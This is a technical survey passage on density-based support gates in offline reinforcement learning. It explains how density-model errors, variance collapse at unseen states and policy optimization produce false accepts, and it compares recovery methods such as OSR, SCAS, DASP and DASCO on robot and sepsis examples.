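Changing units, such as from milligrams to grams, does not affect a gate whose threshold is a quantile of held-out densities, because every log density shifts by the same constant and the threshold shifts with it. A logarithm or tanh transform shifts different points by different amounts, so a quantile threshold does not correct for it. A zero density remains zero in any smooth coordinates, so the simplest definition of support, density above zero, does not depend on the coordinates, but a definition that uses a threshold ε does. The ratio of two densities is also unaffected, because both change by the same factor, but someone has to choose the second density. For the 25 discrete sepsis treatments, the gate uses probabilities instead of densities, and the arbitrary choice is where to draw the boundaries between dose levels.

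### Which of these problems apply to actions

The size of the paradox in images is a poor guide to its size in action spaces, because an image has thousands of dimensions and an action often has fewer than ten. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, looked for the paradox in 47 tabular datasets, comparing normalizing flows with 13 other detectors. It was consistently rare, and flow likelihood was a competitive detector. They attribute the difference from images to lower dimension and to how strongly the features are correlated. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work that found another cause, which is that flows with convolutional layers learn local pixel correlations shared by many kinds of images. That cause doesn't apply to actions such as vectors of joint torques, which have no pixels.

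This is encouraging for gates on low-dimensional actions, but those benchmarks used anomalies fixed in advance and did not search for points where the flow was wrong, as policy optimization does.

The entropy effect is mostly harmless for a support check. A policy that always takes the clinicians' most common treatment has very low entropy and scores higher than the clinicians do, but its actions are supported, so the gate should accept them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no test on single samples beats guessing against every possible foreign distribution, but this result is also mostly harmless here. When the density is exact, the distributions that defeat a density test rearrange probability among equally dense points, which a support constraint permits.

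The entropy effect causes trouble for methods such as SPOT, which let high densities in some states offset low ones in others. If the logged actions follow a six-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density of the mean action is 3 nats higher than the average log-density of the logged actions, so a policy gains 3 nats of slack in every state where it takes the mean action.

Typicality tests help less here than they do for images. In six dimensions, only 1.4% of draws from a standard Gaussian land within one standard deviation of the center, so a strict typicality test would reject the behavior policy's mean action. When the logged actions form a single cluster, the mean action is sensible, with logged actions on all sides.

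Misfit and coordinate dependence occur even with a single action dimension, as the false bump and drug dose examples show. The number of dimensions also depends on what the gate models. A conditional density π̂_β(a|s) covers only the action dimensions, whereas some methods model states and actions jointly and so cover many more.

### What a guarantee has to assume

One of those joint methods comes with a theorem that states exactly how good the density model must be. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (GORMPO), learn a simulator of the environment from the log and train the policy inside it. A density model p_θ(s′,a), fitted to pairs of next state and action, supplies a penalty:

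û(s′,a) = tanh(max(τ − log p_θ(s′,a), 0))

Here τ is the threshold on the log density. The penalty is zero at or above the threshold and approaches 1 far below it. The policy's simulated reward at each step is the predicted reward minus λû.

Let η(π) be the expected total discounted reward of a policy π in the real environment, and η̃(π) the same quantity in the penalized simulator. The theorem says that

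η(π) ≥ η̃(π) − (γ c ε_approx + λ ε_density + ε_reward) / (1−γ)

The term ε_reward is the largest error of the predicted reward, and ε_approx is the simulator error that remains even where data are plentiful. The constants are c = r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest size of a single reward, and λ = γcC, where C describes how fast the simulator gets worse as the true density drops below the threshold. The density model enters through ε_density, which must satisfy

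|log p_θ(s′,a) − log p(s′,a)| ≤ ε_density for every s′ and a

where p is the true density.

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because an error can recur at every step. With γ = 0.99, it equals 100. The weight λ contains the same factor, so the density term is γ C r_max ε_density/(1−γ)², or 9,900 · C r_max ε_density. The discounted return lies between −100 r_max and 100 r_max, so the bound is informative only if C · ε_density is below about 0.02. For C = 1, the density model must be right to within about 2% at every point.

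A second theorem compares the trained policy with the best policy whose total penalty, computed from the true density, is below δ + ε_density/(1−γ). The trained policy falls short by at most 2λδ + (4λ ε_density + 2γ c ε_approx + 2ε_reward)/(1−γ), so the bound multiplies the density error by 4λ/(1−γ).

The assumption fails if the true density is zero anywhere the model's density is positive, because the logarithm of zero is −∞ and no finite ε_density can bound the difference. Models built from Gaussians are positive everywhere, and Le Lan and Dinh observe that deep density models in practice spread probability over the whole input space. Strictly unsupported actions have zero true density, so the assumption fails wherever the logged data have a real gap. If the true density is merely tiny, ε_density is finite but too large to be useful. In the false-bump model, for example, the error at a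 = 0.8 is 28 nats.

The assumption is stricter than the first theorem needs. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.1 is wrong by 8.6 nats at a = 1, but both densities are far below any reasonable threshold, so the penalty is close to 1 either way. Errors matter when they move an action across the threshold or close to it, and they affect the proof of the first theorem only when they make the penalty too small. Because tanh is never above 1, the penalty can't be wrong by more than 1, however bad the density. In the false bump example with τ = −3.13, however, the penalty at a = 0.8 is zero when it should be almost exactly 1, which is almost the largest error possible.

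Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption, since the true density is unknown. They argue that an expressive model trained to convergence satisfies it in practice, and they cite test likelihoods as support. The false-bump model would pass that check with a loss of 0.01 nats. Their own scores are also a weak guide. On data from a hopping robot, the model that best separated clean from noisy data had a much worse test likelihood than another model that also computes exact densities, though they caution that the scores are on different scales.

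Held-out likelihood averages over the states and actions that the behavior policy visited, whereas the proof adds up the penalty's error over those that the learned policy visits. Inside the support, a small average error under the behavior policy can imply a small one under the learned policy, as long as the learned policy does not favor any action too much more than the behavior policy did. But at a = 0.8 the behavior policy's density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so no realistic log would contain an action there to reveal the error. Requiring accuracy at every point avoids this problem because it covers whichever actions the policy chooses after the density model is fixed.

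## How the gate fails at states absent from the logs

Held-out data can test a behavior-density model only in states like those in the log. Elsewhere there is no right answer to test against. The behavior policy is a conditional density,

π_β(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s)

where d(s) is the density of state s under the behavior policy and d(s,a) is the joint density of state and action. At a state that the behavior policy never reaches, both are zero and the ratio is undefined. The maximum-likelihood objective has no term for such a state either, so any density the model returns there is an extrapolation from other states.

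Even when engineers know π_β everywhere, because their own program controlled the robot and they can run it on any state, this does not help at an unseen state. The log holds no outcome for any action there, so the Q-function extrapolates the value of whichever action the agent takes. Every action the gate accepts at an unseen state is therefore a false accept.

### Some action always passes a low threshold

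Controllers usually limit each of the d action dimensions to the range from −1 to 1, so the possible actions fill a box of volume 2^d. If the model keeps all its probability inside the box, its density there averages 2^−d. The largest density is at least the average, so in every state

max_a π̂_β(a|s) ≥ 2^−d

With six action dimensions, the highest density in any state is at least 1/64, a log density of −4.16. A gate with log ε below −4.16 therefore accepts some action in every state, including states absent from the logs. This holds however good the model is, because every density integrates to 1. The same is true of discrete actions. The probabilities of the 25 sepsis treatments sum to 1, so at least one is 4% or more, and a gate with ε below 0.04 accepts some treatment for every patient, even a patient unlike any in the log.

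With a high enough threshold, the gate can reject every action at an unseen state, but only if the model spreads its density widely enough there. Suppose a robot has six joints, and its logged actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 at each joint in every state. A threshold of log ε = −0.10 rejects 1% of these actions. For the gate to reject every action at an unseen state, a Gaussian model's standard deviation there would have to exceed 0.41 at each joint, four times the logged value, and nothing in training makes the model widen that much.

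The problem is worse when the logged behavior is varied. If operators chose almost at random in a tenth of the logged states, the log densities there are close to −4.16. A global threshold that rejects only 1% of all logged actions must accept most of the actions in those states, so it sits near or below −4.16, and the gate accepts at least one action in almost every state.

The bound applies to a Gaussian squashed into the box with a tanh function, but not to a plain Gaussian, which can put probability outside the box.

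### A narrower spread makes an unknown state look familiar

A Gaussian model can assign a higher density to an action at an unseen state than to any logged action. For example, with one action dimension and a standard deviation of 0.1 at the logged states, the peak log density there is 1.38, and the threshold that rejects 1% of logged actions is −1.93. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.05 at an unseen state, the peak there is 2.08. The gate then accepts every action within 0.14 of the predicted mean, even though no data support that mean. With six action dimensions, the same shrinkage in each raises the peak by 4.16 nats, from 8.3 to 12.5.

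A growing spread would help a plain Gaussian gate because it lowers the density everywhere. With tanh squashing, it can instead raise the density near the action limits. If the Gaussian before squashing has a mean of 0 and a spread of 10, about 79% of its probability lies within 0.01 of one of the two limits. The average density in those two strips is about 40, a log density of 3.7, so the gate accepts full force in either direction.

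Both kinds of error have occurred in practice. An appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) reports that a network's predicted variance for a robot's next state occasionally fell to zero or grew toward infinity at unseen states. The fix was to keep the variance between the lowest and highest values found on the training data. In a density gate, the lower limit would stop an unseen state from scoring higher than the most predictable logged state, but the unseen state could still score just as high.

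### Variance collapse around expert demonstrations

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) is the most detailed study of this problem. Its agents learned online, with help from a small set of expert demonstrations. The researchers fitted a Gaussian policy network to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, as for a density gate. They used this network as a reference policy π_0 and subtracted α KL(π‖π_0) from the agent's reward at every step, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

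Rudner and colleagues fitted a network to 25 demonstrations, each 200 steps long, of a simulated five-fingered hand opening a door. The network's variance was small along the demonstrations and should have been larger away from them, but there it was close to zero and kept falling as training went on. They attribute this to maximum likelihood, which uses the network's capacity to fit the demonstrations and does nothing to keep the variance high elsewhere. They found similar collapses in their other tasks.

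The effect on the agent follows from the formula for the divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians. With agent mean μ and spread σ, and reference mean μ_0 and spread σ_0,

KL(π‖π_0) = log(σ_0/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_0)²)/(2σ_0²) − ½

Training also uses the gradient of log π_0 with respect to the action, which is −(a − μ_0)/σ_0². Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient of the policy's loss therefore grows without limit as σ_0 goes to zero, unless the agent's action happens to equal the reference mean. For an agent with a spread of 0.1 whose mean is 0.5 away from the reference mean, the formulas give:

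| Reference spread σ_0 | KL(π‖π_0) in nats | Size of the gradient of log π_0 at the agent's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50.8 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

They tested this on simulated walking and running robots. They fixed the reference mean to one that reached 60% of optimal performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. Smaller variances made the penalty and the gradients larger, and the agents' returns either rose more slowly or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

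Several standard remedies failed to stop the predicted variance from collapsing away from the demonstrations. An entropy bonus, which rewards the network for predicting a wider distribution, reduced the collapse, but variance was still high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, apart from scattered regions of high variance. Penalizing large weights did not fix the problem, and an ensemble of networks still collapsed in some regions. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, gave gradients that grow more slowly. However, its spread also shrank at states away from the demonstrations, and agents trained with it learned nothing useful on the hand tasks.

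What worked was a Gaussian process, a model that compares each new state with every logged one through a similarity function k, called a kernel. Its variance at state s is

k(s,s) − k(s,S̄) k(S̄,S̄)⁻¹ k(S̄,s)

where S̄ stands for the logged states. Far from all of them, the similarities go to zero and so does the second term, so the variance returns to its starting value k(s,s). Suppose there is a single logged state, the starting variance is 1 and the kernel is a bell curve of width ℓ. The variance is 0 at the logged state, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ.

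On the door task, the agent with this reference policy reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps. AWAC, an earlier method that uses the demonstrations without fitting a reference policy, needed about four times as many. To check that the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the Gaussian process's mean. That mean alone succeeded about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, success never exceeded about 20% and later deteriorated, even though those networks had a variance floor of about 0.01. In a density gate, that floor allows a standard deviation as small as 0.1, so an unseen state could still have a peak log density of 1.38 per dimension, the same as the logged states in the example above.

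The Gaussian process gets slower as the log grows, because the time for each density query rises with the square of the number of logged points. On a simulated running robot, one round of training took 46.5 seconds with a Gaussian process on 15,000 points and 12.0 seconds with a network. Without approximations or special hardware, a million points would require about 4,400 times as many kernel computations per query as 15,000.

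Expert demonstrations are an extreme kind of log because they are few and consistent. A log from many clinicians has more variation for the model to fit, so the collapse may be milder, but the likelihood objective still doesn't prevent it.

### A heavy penalty or a false accept

In experiments by Rudner and colleagues, the collapsed variance made the penalty too harsh. The same error can make a density gate too lenient, which is more dangerous. The gate is too lenient when the agent's action is close to the extrapolated mean and too harsh when it is far away.

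The gate in the one-dimensional example has a threshold of −1.93. If the model has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.05 at an unseen state, an action of 0.2 has a log density of −29.9, and the gate rejects it. An action of 0.62 has a log density of 2.0, so the gate accepts it with a better score than any logged action. The online agents were in the first situation because exploration and their Q-functions pulled them away from the reference mean. The penalty then pulled them back toward that mean, even where it was a poor guess.

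SPOT's penalty pulls its policy toward the peaks of the density model at every logged state. Both networks are therefore trained on the same states to produce similar actions, and they may well extrapolate in similar ways. Their agreement at an unseen state is no evidence that the action is safe, since neither network was trained on data there.

Some methods start the agent in exact agreement with the reference policy. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning online from demonstrations, fits a policy to the demonstrations and uses its weights for both the reference policy and the initial agent. The divergence between the two is therefore zero at first in every state, seen or unseen. This is useful for stable learning, but if a gate used that reference policy as its density model, the agent would begin by proposing exactly the actions that the gate scores as most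 familiar.

Squashing actions with a tanh can also make the policy and the density model agree. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) observe in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* that ordinary Gaussian policies with a tanh typically collapse to the action limits away from the data, because the network's output keeps growing as it extrapolates. The gate accepts full force if the policy and the density model saturate at the same limit, and rejects it if they saturate at opposite limits. With six joints there are 64 combinations of limits, so agreement on every joint is far from certain, and it depends only on how the two networks happened to extrapolate.

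### Making the density flat away from the data

Watson and colleagues use log q(a|s)/p(a|s) as a reward, where q is the fitted policy and p is uniform over all actions. They say this log ratio should be zero or higher for logged state-action pairs, negative for other actions at logged states, and zero for every action at unseen states, which means q should be uniform there.

If a model falls back to a flat density at an unseen state, the gate's decision depends only on the threshold ε. With six action dimensions, the log density is −4.16 for every action. If log ε is above that, the gate rejects every action, as it should. If log ε is below it, the gate accepts every action. This is worse than the collapsed model, which at least rejects actions far from its mean.

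To get this behavior without a full Gaussian process, Watson and colleagues make the network's last layer a combination of many periodic functions of the earlier layers' output, with random Gaussian weights. Before training, the layer gives the same spread in every state. Training narrows the distribution of the weights where the data constrain them, and away from the data the spread returns approximately to its starting value. The return would be exact only with infinitely many functions, and Watson and colleagues warn that learning can exploit the remaining errors. They suggest limiting this by refining the reward on data gathered during learning, but an offline agent gathers none.

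Palenicek and colleagues tested this kind of network on 11 simulated manipulation tasks and found a clear benefit over a standard network on six. They measured task success during online learning, where a flat density helps the agent explore. Task success does not show how reliably the density flattens at unseen states, which an offline gate needs in order to reject actions there.

Another approach scores the state separately from the action, as *Beyond Penalization* does.

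### How an agent reaches unseen states

Extrapolation across states matters mainly after deployment, because training usually stays at logged states. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, give three ways for an agent to end up at an unseen state:

- It takes an unsupported action, which leads somewhere the behavior policy never went.
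- The environment is random, so the agent can start in an unseen state or land in one after a supported action.
- Something disturbs it, such as wind or a person bumping into a robot.

A runtime gate can help only at states the logs cover, and a single false accept can lead the agent to a state they don't. There the density is an extrapolation, so the gate may accept another unsupported action that takes the agent further from the data. For example, a sepsis patient who has received an unusual sequence of treatments may reach a condition that no patient in the logs had, and the model's densities for the next treatment are then guesses.

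Mao and colleagues looked for this drift in a simulated running robot. They ran policies trained with two common offline methods, Conservative Q-Learning and TD3+BC, and compared 50,000 states from each with 50,000 states from the log. Both policies reached states outside the log, even though both methods restrict unsupported actions during training. A value function trained online assigned those states extremely low values.

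### Steering the agent back

Offline training normally doesn't teach an agent how to return to familiar states. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) addresses this for robots that start in a random unseen state or are pushed off course by adding a separate recovery policy that moves toward states with a higher estimated density.

Other methods train the main policy to recover. They add Gaussian noise to a logged state s to get a nearby state ŝ that stands in for an unseen one, then train the policy to choose an action at ŝ that leads back to logged states. State Deviation Correction (SDC), from 2022, did this with a learned model of the environment and a second model of the logged transitions.

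*Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) introduced Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), which trains an inverse dynamics model to predict the action that connected a state to the next state, and so avoids predicting the next state. At ŝ, the policy's loss includes its KL divergence from the action that the inverse model predicts for getting from ŝ to the logged next state s′. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under continuity and positivity assumptions, this aligns the next states the policy reaches from ŝ with those in the log.

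OSR trains its inverse model by pairing ŝ, a noisy copy of the logged state s, with the action logged at s, although that action may not lead from ŝ to s′. The error is small when the noise is small, so the method is most credible near the logged states. In the OSR paper's opening example, a walking robot trained with CQL fell over after a push. OSR's loss teaches a policy to respond to small displacements, but a hard push could move the robot well beyond the range of noise used in training.

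The method of Mao and colleagues, SCAS, trains a model M of the environment to predict the next state. The policy then minimizes

exp(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

on average over the log, where V is the estimated value of a state and α sets how much value matters. With α = 1, a next state whose value is 2 higher than the current state's counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as one whose value is the same. This weighting matters because returning to the log is not always good. In the sepsis log, for example, a patient's state can be close to those of patients who died. In one set of runs, setting α to zero, which removes the weighting, clearly lowered the score, and so did setting it very high.

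The same loss applied without noise discourages unsupported actions. Mao and colleagues prove that, in small problems with a table of states, the policy that best satisfies this loss takes only actions the behavior policy could take. SCAS therefore uses no behavior-density model. Its Q-values stayed close to the returns its policy earned, whereas those of SDC and OSR diverged when the researchers removed the CQL penalty that both methods rely on.

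On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets used to compare the density methods, SCAS scores 764.9, slightly below SPOT. On AntMaze, it scores 410.8, about 51 points above SPOT. Unlike SPOT, SCAS used the same tuning values for every dataset. When Mao and colleagues added noise to the actions at test time, SCAS lost less performance than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC.

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) introduces the newest method, Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP). DASP rewards the policy for actions whose predicted next state has high density in the log, rather than steering it toward a particular logged next state. It clips the reward at a threshold because the next state only needs enough density. This is close to a density gate on the next state, and it uses a variational estimate much like SPOT's, so it can also have false accepts.

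Jiang and colleagues checked the estimate by comparing actions from a well-trained policy with random ones. On the running robot, the trained policy's actions averaged a score of 0.64 and the random ones 0.38, close to the 0.61 and 0.37 from predicting the next state with the true dynamics. But random actions are an easy test because they weren't chosen to score well.

DASP totals 909.4 on the same nine locomotion datasets and 411.4 on AntMaze, where SCAS scores almost the same. Comparisons with OSR are harder to interpret because Jiang and colleagues report 881.5 on locomotion for a variant called OSR-10, while Mao and colleagues report 601.4 for OSR. This large gap suggests that a method's version and tuning can matter more than its underlying idea. These scores also come from undisturbed runs, so they provide little evidence about recovery.

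A more direct test uses an external force to push the robots into unseen states. The table shows the scores after the strongest push for policies trained on the "medium" datasets, with the drop from the undisturbed score in brackets. RORL adds a smoothing term to help the agent generalize to unseen states.

| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 35.4 (−47%) | 34.0 (−28%) | 50.8 (−24%) | 54.6 (−22%) |
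| Hopping | 82.1 (−22%) | 75.5 (−17%) | 94.7 (−10%) | 89.5 (−18%) |
| Walking | 71.8 (−30%) | 65.3 (−19%) | 88.6 (−13%) | 89.1 (−18%) |

The DASP losses here are calculated from its listed scores with and without the push. The percentages that Jiang and colleagues print for DASP are 2 to 4 points smaller and do not match those scores. On the corrected figures, OSR-10 loses less than DASP on two of the three robots. DASP scores higher after a push on the running and walking robots mostly because it also scores higher without one. The averages cover only four random seeds.

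OSR-10 and DASP both perform clearly better than RORL under the strongest push, which is reasonable evidence that training on perturbed states helps a simulated robot recover. It is weaker evidence for other settings. Adding Gaussian noise to a logged state produces states close to the log, but a patient with a combination of illnesses that no clinician in the log treated may be far from every logged state. There may also be no treatment that would return such a patient to a logged state.

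## How policy optimization finds actions the gate wrongly accepts

The density model's errors should be rarer at logged states than at unseen ones, because it has training data near them. Even rare errors matter, though, because policy optimization moves the policy toward the highest-scoring action rather than sampling actions at random, and an action that both the Q-function and the density model overrate scores very high.

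### Two errors at the same action

Take the false-bump model again, with logged actions that follow N(0, 0.1²) and a bump around 0.8 that holds 1% of the model's probability. Suppose the learned Q-function in this state is Q̂(a) = 5a. The logged actions, which reach out to about 0.3, bear this line out. The network extends it to 0.8 because nothing in the log contradicts it. A policy trained with SPOT's kind of penalty maximizes

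J(a) = Q̂(a) + λ log π̂_β(a)

with λ here on the raw scale of Q̂, without SPOT's normalization. This function has two peaks. Near the logged actions the model's log density is about 1.37 − 50a², which puts the first peak at a = 0.05/λ. Over the false bump it is about −2.53 − 200(a − 0.8)², which puts the second at a = 0.8 + 0.0125/λ.

| λ | Best supported action | J there | Best action in the false bump | J there |
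|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.825 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.8125 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 2.81 | 0.806 | −1.04 |

At λ = 0.5, the action a = 0.825 has the highest score, even though its true log density is −32.6. If the penalty used the true density, J at that action would be −12.2, and the supported action would score much higher. The supported action would also score higher if the Q-function were right and the true value of a = 0.825 were, say, −3. The failure therefore requires the density model and the Q-function to be wrong at the same action. Both errors come from the same lack of data, and maximizing the sum finds the action where they overlap.

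Raising λ to 2 makes the policy prefer an action inside the support to the false bump, but that action is a = 0.025, only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average logged action. If Q̂ is right inside the support, this action is worth 0.125, while the action at the edge of the support, a = 0.3, is worth 1.5. The policy avoids the false bump only when λ is above about 1, and its action is then worth at most 0.25, a sixth of the value at the edge.

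A hard filter does worse here because it ignores density once an action has passed. With the earlier threshold of −3.13, the gate accepts the bump up to about 0.855, and the highest estimated value among accepted actions, 4.27, is there. Rejecting 1% of logged actions instead of 0.3% would exclude this bump, but not a bump half as wide with the same total probability.

SPOT computes its backup targets with the policy's own action, so the error in the estimate of 4.1 at a = 0.825 spreads to the values of earlier states. Zhang and colleagues add that errors at such actions can come to dominate the Q-function's training loss, since the log has no rewards for those actions to correct them.

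### How many tries it takes

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 0.1% of unsupported actions drawn at random. The probability that it accepts at least one of n independent draws is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 draws and 99% for 5,000. A false accept does harm only if Q̂ is also too high for that action. If that is true of half the false accepts, the probability of at least one harmful accept is 39% for 1,000 draws and 92% for 5,000.

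Training involves far more than 5,000 tries. For example, a million steps with 256 states per batch evaluate the policy's objective 256 million times. The formula does not apply directly to these evaluations, because they are spread over many states and are far from independent. But with so many of them, a low error rate on random actions gives little reassurance (a later section covers better tests).

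Random tries become inefficient as action dimensions are added. In the one-dimensional example, the falsely accepted interval from 0.745 to 0.855 covers about 5.5% of the range from −1 to 1, so 50 random tries would have a 94% chance of finding it. If a false region covered 5.5% of the range in each of six dimensions, it would fill 0.055⁶ of the action space, or about 3 parts in 100 million. Random search would then need about 36 million tries on average to find it.

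A failed random try doesn't show where to try next, but one gradient computation gives the slope of J in every action dimension at once, even at actions the gate rejects. At a = 0.6, the model's log density is −10.5, far below the threshold. The slope of J at λ = 0.5 is still 45 toward the false bump, because the model's density rises in that direction. With a step size of 0.001, the action enters the falsely accepted interval after five steps. The density model supplies most of the slope, so the penalty that should keep the policy away from the false region moves the policy toward it.

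The policy is also a single network for all states, so an update that raises J in one state tends to change the action in similar states too. A smooth density model is likely to have its false bump in those states as well, so the search does not start over in each state, as random tries would.

### A Goodhart effect that needs no intent

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. Its basic model has almost the same form as a density gate. A regulator cannot observe the true goal G, so it permits only states whose proxy M reaches a threshold c. For a density gate, G is log π_β, M is log π̂_β and c is log ε.

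In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are both standard normal, actions with a proxy score of 4 have an average true score of only 2. Taking the maximum over Q-values has this effect even inside the support.

The extremal kind is the main problem for gates. Selection moves the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The first is that the model is accurate only where it was fitted. In the false bump, for example, the density model is off by 0.01 nats at the logged actions and by 30 nats at a = 0.825. The second is that the relationship itself changes. Steering harder may get a car around a corner faster until the tires lose grip, and a straight line fitted to gentle steering would miss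 the change. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, compares extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that typical outputs avoid it while hard optimization leaves the typical range.

The causal kind requires an intervention that changes how the proxy and goal are related. The log is fixed during training, and methods such as SPOT also keep the density model fixed, so the policy cannot change what the density measures. Causal mistakes can still enter through the Q-function. If clinicians gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients and the state does not record how sick they were, the drug will look harmful. A support check does not correct this error, because the drug is well supported in the log.

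The adversarial kind requires a second agent that has its own goals and reacts to the metric. Training a policy involves no such agent. Gradient ascent on a fixed formula is enough to find actions the gate wrongly accepts, even if the policy network has no representation of the gate and no aim of defeating it. Manheim and Garrabrant state that the regressional and extremal kinds require only selection pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against learned scoring models, also treats the adversarial kind separately. It describes that kind as active manipulation of the proxy, which the models in the study were not powerful enough to carry out.

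The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of that distribution is the deciding factor. In the example with two normal distributions, a higher proxy score still means a higher true score on average, though the true score rises only half as much. If large errors are common enough, pushing the proxy further becomes useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). The errors of a density model can be very uneven, like the 0.01 and 30 nats above. They also depend on the goal, since the largest overestimates occur where the true density is lowest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formalization that does not assume the error is independent of the goal.

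### One generator with two jobs

A related failure appeared in methods that replace the density model with a discriminator, like the one that helps to train CPED's flow. The policy takes the role of the generator, whose samples should pass for logged actions, and it maximizes

Q(s,a) + log D(s,a)

where D is the discriminator's probability that action a came from the log. This has the same shape as SPOT's objective, with log D in place of the log density. Vuong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that such methods had done worse than the alternatives and blame a conflict between the two terms. Maximizing value means avoiding the bad actions in the log, while fooling the discriminator means reproducing all of them.

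At the ideal optimum, a single generator provably reweights the logged distribution toward better actions without ever concentrating on the best ones. Suppose the log contains a good action with value 1 and a bad action with value 0 equally often. The optimal policy then puts about 85% of its probability on the good action and 15% on the bad one.

To address this, DASCO adds a second generator. The discriminator receives an equal mixture of samples from both generators, and only the first, the policy, maximizes value. In the example, the policy can take the good action every time while the second generator produces only the bad one, so the mixture still matches the log. If the policy left the support, the second generator could not compensate, and the discriminator would push the policy back.

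This is looser than matching the log but tighter than a true support constraint, because the second generator can't assign an action negative probability. At the optimum, the policy can therefore give an action at most twice its logged probability. If clinicians chose the best treatment 4% of the time, the policy could choose it at most 8% of the time.

DASCO also multiplies the Q-value in the policy's objective by D(s,a)/D(s,a_D), where a_D is the action logged in that state. If the discriminator D scores an action as much less plausible than the logged one, that action's Q-value contributes little to the objective. Vuong and colleagues added this weight because the policy could otherwise still exploit errors in the Q-function. They tested DASCO with each part removed in turn, on the D4RL benchmark and on harder mazes they built by adding noise or bias to the logged actions.

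| Dataset | Full method | Without the second generator | Without the weight on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium-expert | 93.8 | 79.8 | 91.1 |
| Hopping robot, medium-expert | 110.9 | 95.1 | 106.7 |
| Large maze, biased | 63.9 | 55.0 | not tested |
| Large maze, noisy | 54.3 | 45.1 | not tested |
| Large maze, play | 64.4 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Large maze, diverse | 74.1 | not tested | 0.0 |

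Removing the second generator lowers the score by 9 to 16 points. Removing the weight has little effect on the two robots but makes the method fail in the two mazes. Vuong and colleagues suggest that the mazes need many rounds of value estimation and policy improvement, and that the policy can exploit value errors again in each round. On the six standard AntMaze datasets, the full method scores a total of 506.1, compared with 431.3 for Implicit Q-Learning.

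The ideal single generator gives zero probability to any action that the log could not contain, so its loss comes from compromise inside the support, not from false accepts. The maze scores of zero fit the optimization failure better, since the objective included a learned support score that did not constrain the policy. This is an inference from returns, because Vuong and colleagues did not measure whether the failing policies took unsupported actions.

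Unlike a frozen density model, a discriminator keeps training on the policy's own samples, so an unsupported action it wrongly accepts becomes an example of a fake in its next update.

### Checks against an independent estimate of support

The most direct test would train a policy against a density gate, collect the actions the policy ends up choosing, and score them with a separate estimate of support not used in training. There is little evidence of this kind. The published checks use a different gate, use no gate, or judge the actions by the gate's own score.

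The closest is *LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2025), which trains a diffusion model with two outputs, one fitted to all logged actions and the other to the 20% with the highest estimated advantage. As the model turns noise into an action, a gate computes the likelihood ratio of the path so far under the two outputs, and moves the sample toward the high-advantage output only if the ratio is large enough. Optionally, each step also moves the action along the gradient of a learned Q-function. To check the final actions, Sun and Cheng find the 50 logged states most similar to the current one and flag an action if it lies further from the actions taken there than the 95th percentile of logged distances. The table shows the percentage of actions flagged, averaged over ten seeds.

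| Dataset | Gate alone | Value step alone | Gate and value step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, medium-replay | 1.14 | 13.13 | 13.93 |
| Hopping, medium-replay | 1.84 | 6.32 | 6.67 |
| Walking, medium-replay | 0.41 | 3.76 | 3.86 |
| Running, medium | 3.61 | 5.11 | 5.02 |
| Hopping, medium | 9.21 | 9.30 | 11.32 |
| Walking, medium | 10.79 | 5.28 | 4.94 |

Adding the value step to the gate raised the share of flagged actions on five of the six datasets, twelvefold on the first. It lowered the share on the walking robot's medium dataset, which Sun and Cheng treat as an exception. With the value step, the gate made little difference to the flagged share.

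These numbers show that maximizing a learned value moves actions away from the data, but they are weaker evidence that it finds actions a density gate wrongly accepts. The gate chooses between two outputs of one model and never checks the finished action, so the value step can move an action without any test of the result. Each entry also comes from the setting that gave that method its highest return, and this selection may favor large value steps.

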